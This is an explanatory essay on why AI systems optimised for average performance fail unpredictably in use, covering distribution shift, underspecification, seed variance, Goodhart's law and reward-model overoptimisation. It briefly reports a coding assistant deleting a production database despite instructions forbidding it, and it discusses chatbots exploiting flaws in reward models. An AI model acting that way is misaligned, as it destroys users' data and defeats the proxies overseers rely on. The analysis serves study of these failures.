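# Why AI systems optimised for average performance behave unpredictably in use, and how their failures are detected and bounded

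## What optimising a system for average performance means

In machine learning, developers build a program by adjusting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), one of the field's founding papers, treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming. Most of today's prominent AI systems are built this way, including the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, chatbots, and the "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer.

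Developers usually know quite well how often an AI system errs, on average, on data like the data they tested it on. But they often cannot say which cases it will get wrong, how it will get them wrong, or whether it would do the same thing on a second attempt. Engineers call this *unpredictability*, and it can persist even when the average error rate is low and well known. The way developers make and check a model helps explain why.

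### Fitting a model

To build a pedestrian detector, for example, developers collect, say, a million street photographs, and people mark each one with the right answer, pedestrian or no pedestrian. The *model* is a mathematical function that turns a photograph into an answer, and its answer depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. The parameters are random at the start, so the model's answers are useless.

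The developers then choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In practice they prefer a smoother measure, which also penalises a right answer given with low confidence, because the training algorithm has to compute which small change in each parameter would lower the loss. The algorithm does this for a batch of photographs, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the step many thousands of times.

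The quantity that everyone would like to make small is the *expected loss*, also called the risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(X, Y, f(X))]

X is an input (a photograph), Y is the right answer, f is the model, f(X) is its output and ℓ is the loss. E is the average over every case the data source could produce, weighted by how often each occurs. Because of this weighting, if errors count 1 and successes 0, a kind of scene that makes up one case in ten thousand can add at most one ten-thousandth to the risk, however dangerous it is to get that scene wrong.

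Nobody can compute R(f). As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out, the learner has to minimise a quantity that it cannot evaluate, since the underlying distribution (the full range of cases with their frequencies) is unknown. Developers therefore minimise the average loss over the n examples they happen to have:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Chatbots are first trained the same way. The input is a stretch of text, the right answer is the word that came next, and the loss is larger the less probability the model gave to that word. Later stages of training replace the loss with a reward, for instance for completing a task, and try to raise its average. Either way, training optimises an average over a collection of cases.

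A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them, which is called *overfitting*. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains that the usual statistical results, which tie the average over a sample to the true average, do not hold for a model's score on its own training data. They fail because the training algorithm picked the model for doing well on those examples. Developers therefore set part of the collection aside before training and score the finished model on it. This is the *same-distribution test*, which technical papers call the i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". The score estimates the model's *average performance*.

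Training selects a model's parameters by their average performance, and researchers then use another average, taken over test data, to select which models people use and copy. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) sums up the field's method as one simple trick: split the data in two, allow anything on the training part, and rank the competing models on the test part. He also sets out the critics' case against it, including the charge that researchers overfit the shared test sets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes up Hardt's name for the practice, the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method is justified largely by beating the best previous score.

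### What follows from a good test score

If the developers draw their test images at random and use them only once, a standard inequality limits how far the measured error rate is likely to differ from the true one. With 50,000 test images, the chance of a gap wider than one percentage point is below one in ten thousand. This holds for any model, so developers can use the result without understanding how the model works internally.

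An error rate of 1% on 50,000 images means 500 errors. The rate is the same whether those errors fall at random or mostly on people in wheelchairs, and whether the missed pedestrians stood on the pavement or in front of the car. It applies to images from the same source as the test images, which may differ from those the car will encounter.

Even on data from that source, the model is only approximately right. The search for parameters stops when further adjustment brings little improvement, or when the loss on held-out data starts to rise, so the resulting model is good but not necessarily the best. The training data are a sample, so the parameters that fit them best are not quite the ones that fit the source best. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* plots the two loss curves for a toy problem, and their lowest points are close but do not coincide. The loss is also only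 a rough substitute for what people want from the system. Passengers and pedestrians want a car that does not hit people, but training minimises a smoothed penalty averaged over photographs.

Valiant's theory of *probably approximately correct* learning turns this approximateness into a guarantee. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) introduces it with a child who learns to recognise dogs in a picture book while an adult says which pictures show one. The child forms a rule from random examples, and the rule is *approximately correct* if it errs on at most a small fraction ε of future pictures. The theory does not require exact correctness, because ruling out mistakes on very rare "corner cases" could require seeing every possible picture. The child reaches such a rule only *probably*, with a small chance δ of failure, because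 the random examples may be unrepresentative.

For the simplest case the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the learner chooses from a list of N candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and keeps any rule that fits all m examples. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

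m = ln(N/δ) / ε

With a million candidate rules, and with ε and δ both at 1%, about 1,840 examples are enough. (For a large neural network the list of candidates is so long that this formula usually asks for more data than anyone has, and developers lean on the held-out test instead.)

Every step of the argument, like the inequality for the test score, assumes that the examples and the future cases come from the same distribution. Neither the argument nor the inequality can be used to detect when they don't. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest, where what it learned may be of no use.

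### Day and night

A made-up case shows how little it takes. Suppose the pedestrian detector is right on 99.5% of daytime images and on 75% of night images, and that night images make up 2% of the developers' collection. The test score is

0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 75% = 99.0%

A delivery firm then puts the detector in vans that work into the evening, so that 40% of the images are night images:

0.60 × 99.5% + 0.40 × 75% = 89.7%

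The error rate has gone from about 1% to 10.3%. That is roughly ten times as many errors, and nobody has touched the model.

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data people tested a system on and the data it receives in use. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) lists "concept shift" and "dataset shift" among its other names. Many shifts do no damage. If the vans drove only by day, the detector would score 99.5%, better than in the test. A shift that raises the error rate is a *harmful* one. Lighting is a realistic cause. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that vision systems can fail to recognise objects under new lighting, from new viewpoints or against new backgrounds.

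In hindsight, the problem was visible in the test data. Out of 10,000 test images, the system made 49 errors on the 9,800 daytime images and 50 on the 200 night images. Sorting the errors by time of day would have shown that about half of them came from 2% of the images. But somebody would have had to suspect that time of day mattered, and street scenes also differ in rain, camera height, clothing, road surface and many other ways. Jensen and colleagues report that operators of such systems can find it extremely difficult to forecast which changes will hurt performance, and that performance can drop off "cliffs" with little warning.

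Small samples make this worse. A test set of 1,000 images would include only 20 taken at night. If the system got five of those wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its night error rate would run from about 9% to 49%. If the developers had collected no images with snow, the test could not measure the error rate in snow at all.

### Four things people call unpredictability

The detector is unpredictable in the sense that its owners did not know where it would fail. People also use "unpredictable" to describe other problems, and a remedy for one can fail to fix the others.

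The most common complaint is not knowing which inputs a system will fail on. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One car's results can be predicted well with a simple curve based on how winding the road is, and another's with one based on fog. Predicting the results of two more requires both factors. The last two follow no simple pattern in either factor, and may follow no pattern at all. Passengers setting off into the mountains could decide sensibly whether to trust the car that struggles with bends, but with the last two they could only gamble, and the average wouldn't help them tell the cars apart. The paper concludes that the more predictable system is preferable if all else is equal. That seems hard to dispute, but it is harder to decide how much average performance to give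 up for predictability.

A system may also behave differently from one run to the next on the same task. Agents built on language models routinely do this because their software usually picks words partly by chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents with 50% accuracy can therefore score very differently: one that solves the same half of the tasks every time scores 1, while one that has a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0. Users can learn which tasks the first agent fails and work around them, but experience won't help them predict when the second will fail.

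An accuracy figure also doesn't reflect the severity of failures, since a formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. They keep their safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

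The last usage differs from the others because it need not involve failure. A capable system can reach a known goal by a route nobody foresaw. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims to prove that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even when they know its final goals. It argues that a person who could predict every decision of such a system could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the premise. The argument applies only to systems smarter than any person, so it has no bearing on an ordinary pedestrian detector. It also rules out only exact prediction of each step. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves but can still safely bet that the program will win, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.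 People often want such systems to find unforeseen routes, but these routes do harm when they violate a constraint that nobody thought to write into the goal.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that unpredictability is intrinsic even to "frozen" systems, which stop learning before release. The detector in the vans was one such system. The researchers trace the unpredictability to overfitting and to training data that represent some regions of the possible inputs poorly. In both cases, a tiny change in the input can produce an abrupt change in the output. They also report a preliminary consensus among vehicle regulators against letting systems learn on the road. Freezing a model lets an inspector certify one fixed version, but it does not make that version's outputs predictable.

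Researchers disagree about what causes this unpredictability and how much of it to accept. Some attribute it to optimisation itself, either because training leaves much of a model's behaviour outside the test data undetermined (*underspecification*) or because optimising a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, produces behaviour nobody intended. Others expect most of it to disappear as models improve. A third group accepts some unpredictability in return for what the systems can do. A fourth considers it unacceptable in critical uses, which they say need a precise statement, written in advance, of what the system must and must not do.

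## The view that training leaves deployed behaviour undetermined

If the developers of the pedestrian detector retrain it with the same photographs and code, changing only the random starting values of its parameters, the new detector will probably also score about 99.0%. But it may make different mistakes, and the test does not guarantee that the two detectors will behave alike in snow.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022; preprint 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues identify underspecification as a key reason why AI systems misbehave after release. They call the full procedure of training and validating a model a *pipeline*. A pipeline is *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test scores. This happens because developers ask only for a high average score, which many different models can achieve.

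### Breaking ties by accident

Let R* be the lowest expected loss R(f) that the pipeline can reach on the developers' own data source. The models that matter for the argument are the ones in the set

{ f : R(f) ≤ R* + ε }

where ε is a difference too small for the developers to measure or care about. A same-distribution test can throw out the models outside this set, but it cannot rank the ones inside. Something else has to settle which of them the developers end up with. In practice it is a handful of details that engineers regard as arbitrary, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order in which the training examples arrive.

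These differences matter only if the models in the set behave differently on new kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues argue that they often behave very differently, so that an accident with no effect on the test score determines what the system does in use. More test data from the same source would let the developers detect smaller differences in R(f), but it would not distinguish two models that are equally good on that source and differ only elsewhere.

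Averaging makes such near-ties common. Suppose two retrained versions of the pedestrian detector are both right on 99.5% of daytime images, but one gets 70% of night images right and the other 80%. If only 2% of the test images were taken at night, they would score 98.9% and 99.1%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 10,000 test images. In the delivery vans, where 40% of images are taken at night, the same two detectors would score 87.7% and 91.7%.

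A very small difference at the start of training can change how the finished network behaves. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of image classifiers from identical starting points, except that he multiplied one randomly chosen parameter in one of the networks by 1.001. After a long training run, the two networks gave different answers on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs that started from entirely different random numbers. Fixing most of the sources of randomness therefore barely reduces the variation, because training amplifies whatever small difference is left.

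### When every retrained model has the same fault

A system can also fail in use because it learned the wrong thing from its training data, in which case chance plays little part. D'Amour and colleagues treat this *structural* failure as a separate problem.

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before they photograph it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 skin images. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink. The network mistook 17 of the 107 harmless moles for melanomas when they were unmarked, and 58 when they were marked. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the images, it mistook only 3.

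The ink raised the network's melanoma scores for benign moles and melanomas alike. The network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. The researchers suggest that ink may have been common in the melanoma images the network learned from, because doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them. If so, ink helped to predict melanoma in the training data, and a network that used it would have scored better on a test drawn from the same distribution than one that ignored it.

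In a structural failure, the bad model scores better than the good one on the developers' own data, so training will repeatedly produce it. If the two score equally well, as in an underspecified pipeline, training may produce either.

The ink study tested one finished network, so it cannot show whether a retrained one would have had the same fault. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) had no access to the commercial network or its training images, so they tried to recreate its fault with public data. They removed images of inked harmless moles from their training set, added altered copies of the inked melanomas, and varied the number of copies to control how strongly the model associated ink with cancer. Skewed data were enough to produce the fault on purpose, which supports the structural reading but doesn't prove that the commercial network acquired its fault in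 the same way.

Developers can, in principle, tell a structural fault from underspecification by retraining the model several times and testing each version on the troublesome images. If every version fails, the data or the goal is at fault; if only some fail, the training pipeline has left the behaviour undetermined. Real failures can combine both, with every version losing accuracy but some losing much more than others. Better data can cure a structural fault, but Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* points out that behaviour can still vary between training runs after developers have dealt with the known problems in their data.

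### An epidemic model with two answers

Underspecification does not require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with the SIR model, a standard tool of epidemiology that has just two adjustable numbers. It divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or removed (meaning recovered or dead). If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then

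dS/dt = −β × S × I

dI/dt = β × S × I − I/D

Here β is the transmission rate, roughly the number of people an infected person infects per day while almost everybody is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious.

Suppose a health agency fits this model to the first few weeks of an outbreak. Almost everybody is still susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to

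dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

which describes exponential growth at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts therefore fix that one difference and contain almost no information about β and D separately.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. One version of the model has β = 0.4 and D = 5 days, and another has β = 0.25 and D = 20 days. Both have a growth rate of 0.2 a day (0.4 − 0.2 and 0.25 − 0.05), so cases double about every three and a half days. Starting from one case in a city of a million, both predict about 400 current cases on day 30. Holding back some of the early data as a test set would not help the agency choose between them, since both would pass.

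The later course of the epidemic depends on the product R₀ = β × D, the number of people whom one case infects at the start. It is 2 in the first version and 5 in the second. To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R₀ × S), and integrate from the start of the outbreak, when S is about 1 and I about 0:

I = 1 − S + ln(S)/R₀

Infections stop rising when dI/dt is zero, which happens at S = 1/R₀. Putting that in gives

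peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

| | β | D | Early growth rate | R₀ | Peak infected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.4 | 5 days | 0.2 a day | 2 | 15% |
| Second version | 0.25 | 20 days | 0.2 a day | 5 | 48% |

In the city of a million, that is the difference between about 153,000 and 478,000 people infected at the same time. A hospital planner would need to know which to expect, and the fitting software will give an answer. It starts from an initial guess for β and D and adjusts them until the curve fits. A whole line of pairs fits, so the pair it stops at depends on the initial guess. In the version that D'Amour and colleagues ran, the predicted course of the epidemic did vary with the starting values.

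The example has no structural fault. The equations may be exactly right for the disease, and the true pair of values is among the candidates, but the case counts don't distinguish it from the others. An epidemiologist would resolve this by measuring how long patients stay infectious, which is information from outside the case counts. Knowing what to measure is much harder with a neural network, because it has millions of parameters and none has a name like "days infectious".

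### Retraining the same model fifty times

To see whether this happens in ordinary AI systems, D'Amour and colleagues retrained existing kinds of models many times. In the simplest experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines all the random choices in a training run. On the ordinary test, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. They were then given a *stress test*, which measures one required behaviour that the ordinary test does not. This test used pixelated versions of the photographs, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

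If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and the worst of 50 copies would typically be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. A company that trained one copy, as companies usually do, would get one of those 50 at random and could not tell which from its test score.

The medical experiments are smaller, but they resemble real products more closely. The team trained 10 models, again differing only in the seed, to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models performed similarly on the standard test, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. A clinic could cause this kind of distribution shift just by buying a new camera.

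In the genetics example, the arbitrary choice was which variants to include in a *genetic risk score*, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants in a person's DNA. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so one can often stand in for another. The researchers built 1,000 scores that made this choice differently and tested each on British people, for whom the scores were built, and on non-British people. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so a score's performance in British people accounted for only about 2% (0.135 squared) of the variation in its performance in non-British people. The likely mechanism is the same as in the epidemic example, since variants that are interchangeable in one population may not be inherited together in another.

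They also retrained the language model BERT and models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Again, versions with similar test scores differed when the team tested for particular behaviours.

### How much of the variation is noise

A sceptic can reply that the versions don't really differ, because scores on any finite test depend partly on luck. If 50 equally good students sit the same exam, their marks will vary, but the top scorer won't know more than the rest. Perhaps the scores of retrained models also vary only by luck, and the variation looks larger on stress tests because those tests are often smaller.

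Jordan made this case by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, with a different seed each time. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, which in this field is enough to look like a research advance. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If lucky seeds produced better models, the runs that did well on one half would also do well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

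He also found a way to separate the luck from real differences. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test image i wrong. If each run's errors on different images are independent of one another, like tosses of many differently weighted coins, then the variance of the test score between runs is

(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

Any variance beyond this comes from correlated errors, where a run that fails on one image is more likely to fail on others, which is what it means for one model to be worse than another. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. He estimated the real standard deviation at 0.033 points by slightly rescaling the small excess. For 1,000 runs of a smaller ResNet on ImageNet, it was 0.034. The seed therefore barely affects average accuracy on data like the training data.

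That is consistent with the argument of D'Amour and colleagues, which requires the retrained models to perform equally well on the ordinary test. The doubt is whether their differences on the stress tests are due to chance. To address it, the researchers ran significance tests, including permutation tests on ObjectNet (photographs of household objects in odd positions and places) and a z-test on the retinal models. The z-test gave p = 0.007, so chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme about seven times in a thousand. That is decent evidence for 10 models and one new camera, though a repeat with more of both would be useful. A significance test also doesn't establish how large the real difference is.

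By Jordan's formula, luck with the test images cannot explain the spread in results on the pixelated photographs. No term εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) can exceed ¼, so independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above 1/(2√n). The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, which puts the ceiling at 0.22 points. D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than ten times as much.

The genetic result is harder to interpret. A low correlation shows that a score's performance in British people is a poor guide to its performance in non-British people. It does not by itself show that the 1,000 scores differ in quality among non-British people, because the correlation would also be low if the differences in their non-British results were only sampling error. Establishing real differences requires comparing the spread of the non-British results with the spread that sampling error alone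 would produce.

Jordan himself provides some of the best evidence for the view that his work seemed to threaten. He took the 1,000 ImageNet models and applied the same correction to their scores on other collections of images:

| Test images | Real standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet test set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and places | 0.179 points |
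| ImageNet-R, artistic renderings | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

Once chance variation is removed, the runs differ five to eight times as much on the three shifted collections as on the original. The underspecification argument predicts this result, which Jordan reports as an exception to his main finding and says he cannot explain.

With a standard deviation of 0.257 points on drawings, the best and worst of 50 runs will usually differ by more than a point, which few buyers of an image classifier would worry about. The spread on pixelated photographs was nine times larger. Retraining therefore seems to make a small difference on some kinds of new data and a large one on others, and nobody has a rule for predicting which.

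Jordan's result concerns averages, and two models with the same average can still fail on different cases, so the noise objection does not rule out this kind of unpredictability. For example, 36% of his runs correctly classified one particular picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. He also proves an earlier result by other researchers, that two runs will disagree about as often as a single run is wrong, provided that the share of runs choosing a label matches how often that label is correct. Among the pictures that 30% to 40% of runs label "cat", for instance, 30% to 40% must be cats. His networks come close to meeting this condition. Their error rate was around 5.6%, and pairs of runs disagreed on roughly 5% of the pictures.

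This matters to anyone who relies on such a system. A radiographer who has worked with one version for a year may have learned which images it tends to get wrong. If the supplier then ships a retrained version with the same accuracy, some of that knowledge is out of date.

### Language models

Repeating these experiments on large language models is expensive because each repetition means training the whole model again. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the Pythia models, a family of language models built for research, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and released the results. The largest has 410 million parameters, making it far smaller than today's chatbots.

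In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models trained from different random seeds. For each word, they measured the difference between the models' next-word probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. During training, the models started out alike, converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster and the smaller ones never did, which is relevant to whether scale will make systems more predictable.

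The agreement was also uneven. Models from different seeds settled on similar probabilities for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but agreed less reliably on rare words and on content words, which carry most of the meaning. This may be because a rare word contributes little to the average loss, so training does little to constrain how the model handles it, much as it did little to constrain how the detector handled night images. The study measured the pattern but did not measure its cause. Two models can also assign slightly different probabilities to a word and still write the same sentence, so differences in probabilities do not always lead to differences in behaviour.

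An odd training run isn't always a case of underspecification. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the 410-million-parameter Pythia models and found that seeds 3 and 4 produced models very unlike the rest. According to van der Wal and colleagues, both runs had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training, and both were outliers in performance. A developer would probably have noticed and discarded them. D'Amour and colleagues' argument is about models that look equally good, so these two runs shouldn't count as support for it.

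The same caution applies to one of Jordan's results. He ran *fine-tuning*, a short extra training for a particular task, 1,000 times on each of two sizes of BERT. The task was judging whether two sentences mean the same. The real standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. The larger model's variation is real, but it shows up on the ordinary test, so a developer can run the fine-tuning several times and keep the best result. That won't work with an underspecified pipeline, because its runs score about the same on the ordinary test.

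### Choosing a better seed

Training many versions, running a stress test and keeping the best one works only if a version that does well on one kind of unfamiliar data also does well on others. Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet models showed little sign of this. A model's accuracy on drawings was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001, where 1 would mean that one score fully determines the other). The only pair of collections with a noticeable link was drawings and artistic renderings (R² = 0.14), and both contain many sketches.

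*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varied widely from seed to seed. *Certified robustness* is the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the input will alter the model's answer. Whether the differences between seeds persisted on new data depended on the dataset. For models that read handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. These differences were real and lasting, unlike the accuracy differences that Jordan found on CIFAR-10. For models trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. The researchers conclude that a seed that does well on one test set is not guaranteed to do well on new data.

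Choosing among retrained models can therefore be worthwhile when the developers know what kind of data the system will receive and can test on it. A hospital about to install a new camera can collect images from that camera and compare ten retrained models on them. For a shift that nobody has thought of, the hospital can't run such a test, so it has to use whichever model it happened to get.

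## The view that pressure on a proxy measure produces unforeseen behaviour

If the hospital compares ten retrained models on images from its new camera and keeps the best scorer, it should expect that model to do slightly worse in the clinic than in the comparison, because part of its score was probably luck with the test images. With a hundred candidates, luck will have raised the winning score by more.

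People who attribute this unpredictability to optimisation see it as the mild form of a general problem. A score is nearly always a proxy for what people want, and the harder developers select on it, the more the result reflects the difference between the proxy and the goal. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and usually say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

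### The luck in a winning score

Suppose that every candidate's score is its true quality plus some noise, that the two are independent, and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for what a score implies about quality. With both averages at zero, it is

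expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Here the variances are equal, so on average half of any score is quality and half is luck. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Number of candidates | Expected winning score | Expected quality of the winner | Disappointment |
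|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

As a buyer looks at more candidates, the chosen one tends to fall further short of its score, but it also tends to be better. A buyer who knew the two variances could correct for the shortfall by halving every score, and would never regret having looked at more candidates. Ordinary noise therefore makes scores misleading, but it doesn't make a longer search harmful.

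### When a longer search makes things worse

This result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A candidate can reach a score of 6 with a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or with a quality of 0 and an error of 6. The even split is about 8,000 times as likely under the bell curve, so an outstanding score is good evidence of high quality.

Some errors have *heavy tails*, which means that extreme values are uncommon but much more frequent than under a bell curve. Imagine a scoring program that measures quality exactly, except that a bug adds an enormous bonus to one candidate in a thousand on average. The bonuses vary so much in size that quality has no effect on which of the affected candidates scores highest. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates then has an expected quality of 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.3. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63%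 chance that the bug affects at least one, and the winner's expected quality drops to 1.2. Among 10,000, the winner almost certainly won because of the bug, and its expected quality is 0, the same as for a candidate picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for error that is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, raising the score required for selection eventually returns expected quality to its starting level. If the error's tail is light enough, expected quality keeps rising, provided quality has no upper limit.

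People cannot rate every answer a chatbot produces, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may give no protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could get a huge average reward by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates, while remaining almost identical to the original the rest of the time.

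The two reward models the researchers tested seemed mostly light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. This is reassuring, but the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality, and the researchers think that real reward models violate this. In their counterexample, scoring is exact for every candidate whose quality is above 1 or below −1, but adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre candidates in between. About one draw in a billion produces an excellent candidate that scores above 6, while about one in a thousand produces a mediocre candidate that does so because of noise, so mediocre candidates take nearly all the top scores. The error still averages zero at every level of quality, so an ordinary check for bias would not detect the problem.

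### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case, in which people value several attributes of the world but tell a machine about only some of them.

Their example is a system that decides which posts to show people online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers instruct the system to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

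| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would see the proxy score improve throughout. Total value would also rise at first, because revenue started low and could be raised with little loss elsewhere. After that, each further gain in the proxy would remove more value than it added.

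The omitted attributes fall all the way to their minimum because the system could use anything left above it to raise the proxy score. If well-being were still above zero at the end, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue, so the proxy score could not have been at its maximum. The same argument applies to anything else the designers value but left out, provided it draws on the same limited resources.

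Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further assumptions to show that optimisation must eventually leave people worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large amount. As an attribute grows, further gains in it must become less valuable or take more resources, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. In the table, no attribute can fall below zero, which limits the loss. The optimisation must also run long enough, and a system that stopped partway would have done some good. These conditions seem plausible for a ranking system with a fixed amount of attention to allocate. They are less plausible where the omitted attribute doesn't compete with the measured ones, since a more accurate spam filter need not reduce anybody's privacy.

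Slightly rewarding the wrong thing can be enough to produce unforeseen behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is a theoretical paper about proxies that reward a goal but also give a small reward for a useful step towards it. In its analysis, the best policy under such a proxy can be to stay at the intermediate step for good. Reaching the goal earns a much larger reward, but a long stretch without reward follows, so the average is lower than it would be from staying.

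### Reward models under pressure

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its rankings of pairs of answers. They then treated the large model's score as the goal and a small model's score as the proxy.

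They optimised the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks one. In both cases the true score rose, levelled off and then fell as the optimisation went on. For best-of-n, the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where R is the improvement in the true score and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The number α gives the early rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

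Independent bell-curve noise cannot produce this fall, as the first table shows. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the proxy scoring answers unlike any it had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Optimisation therefore creates its own distribution shift. A reward model can pass a test on answers like those it learned from, and the chatbot's training can then move the answers outside the range that the test covered.

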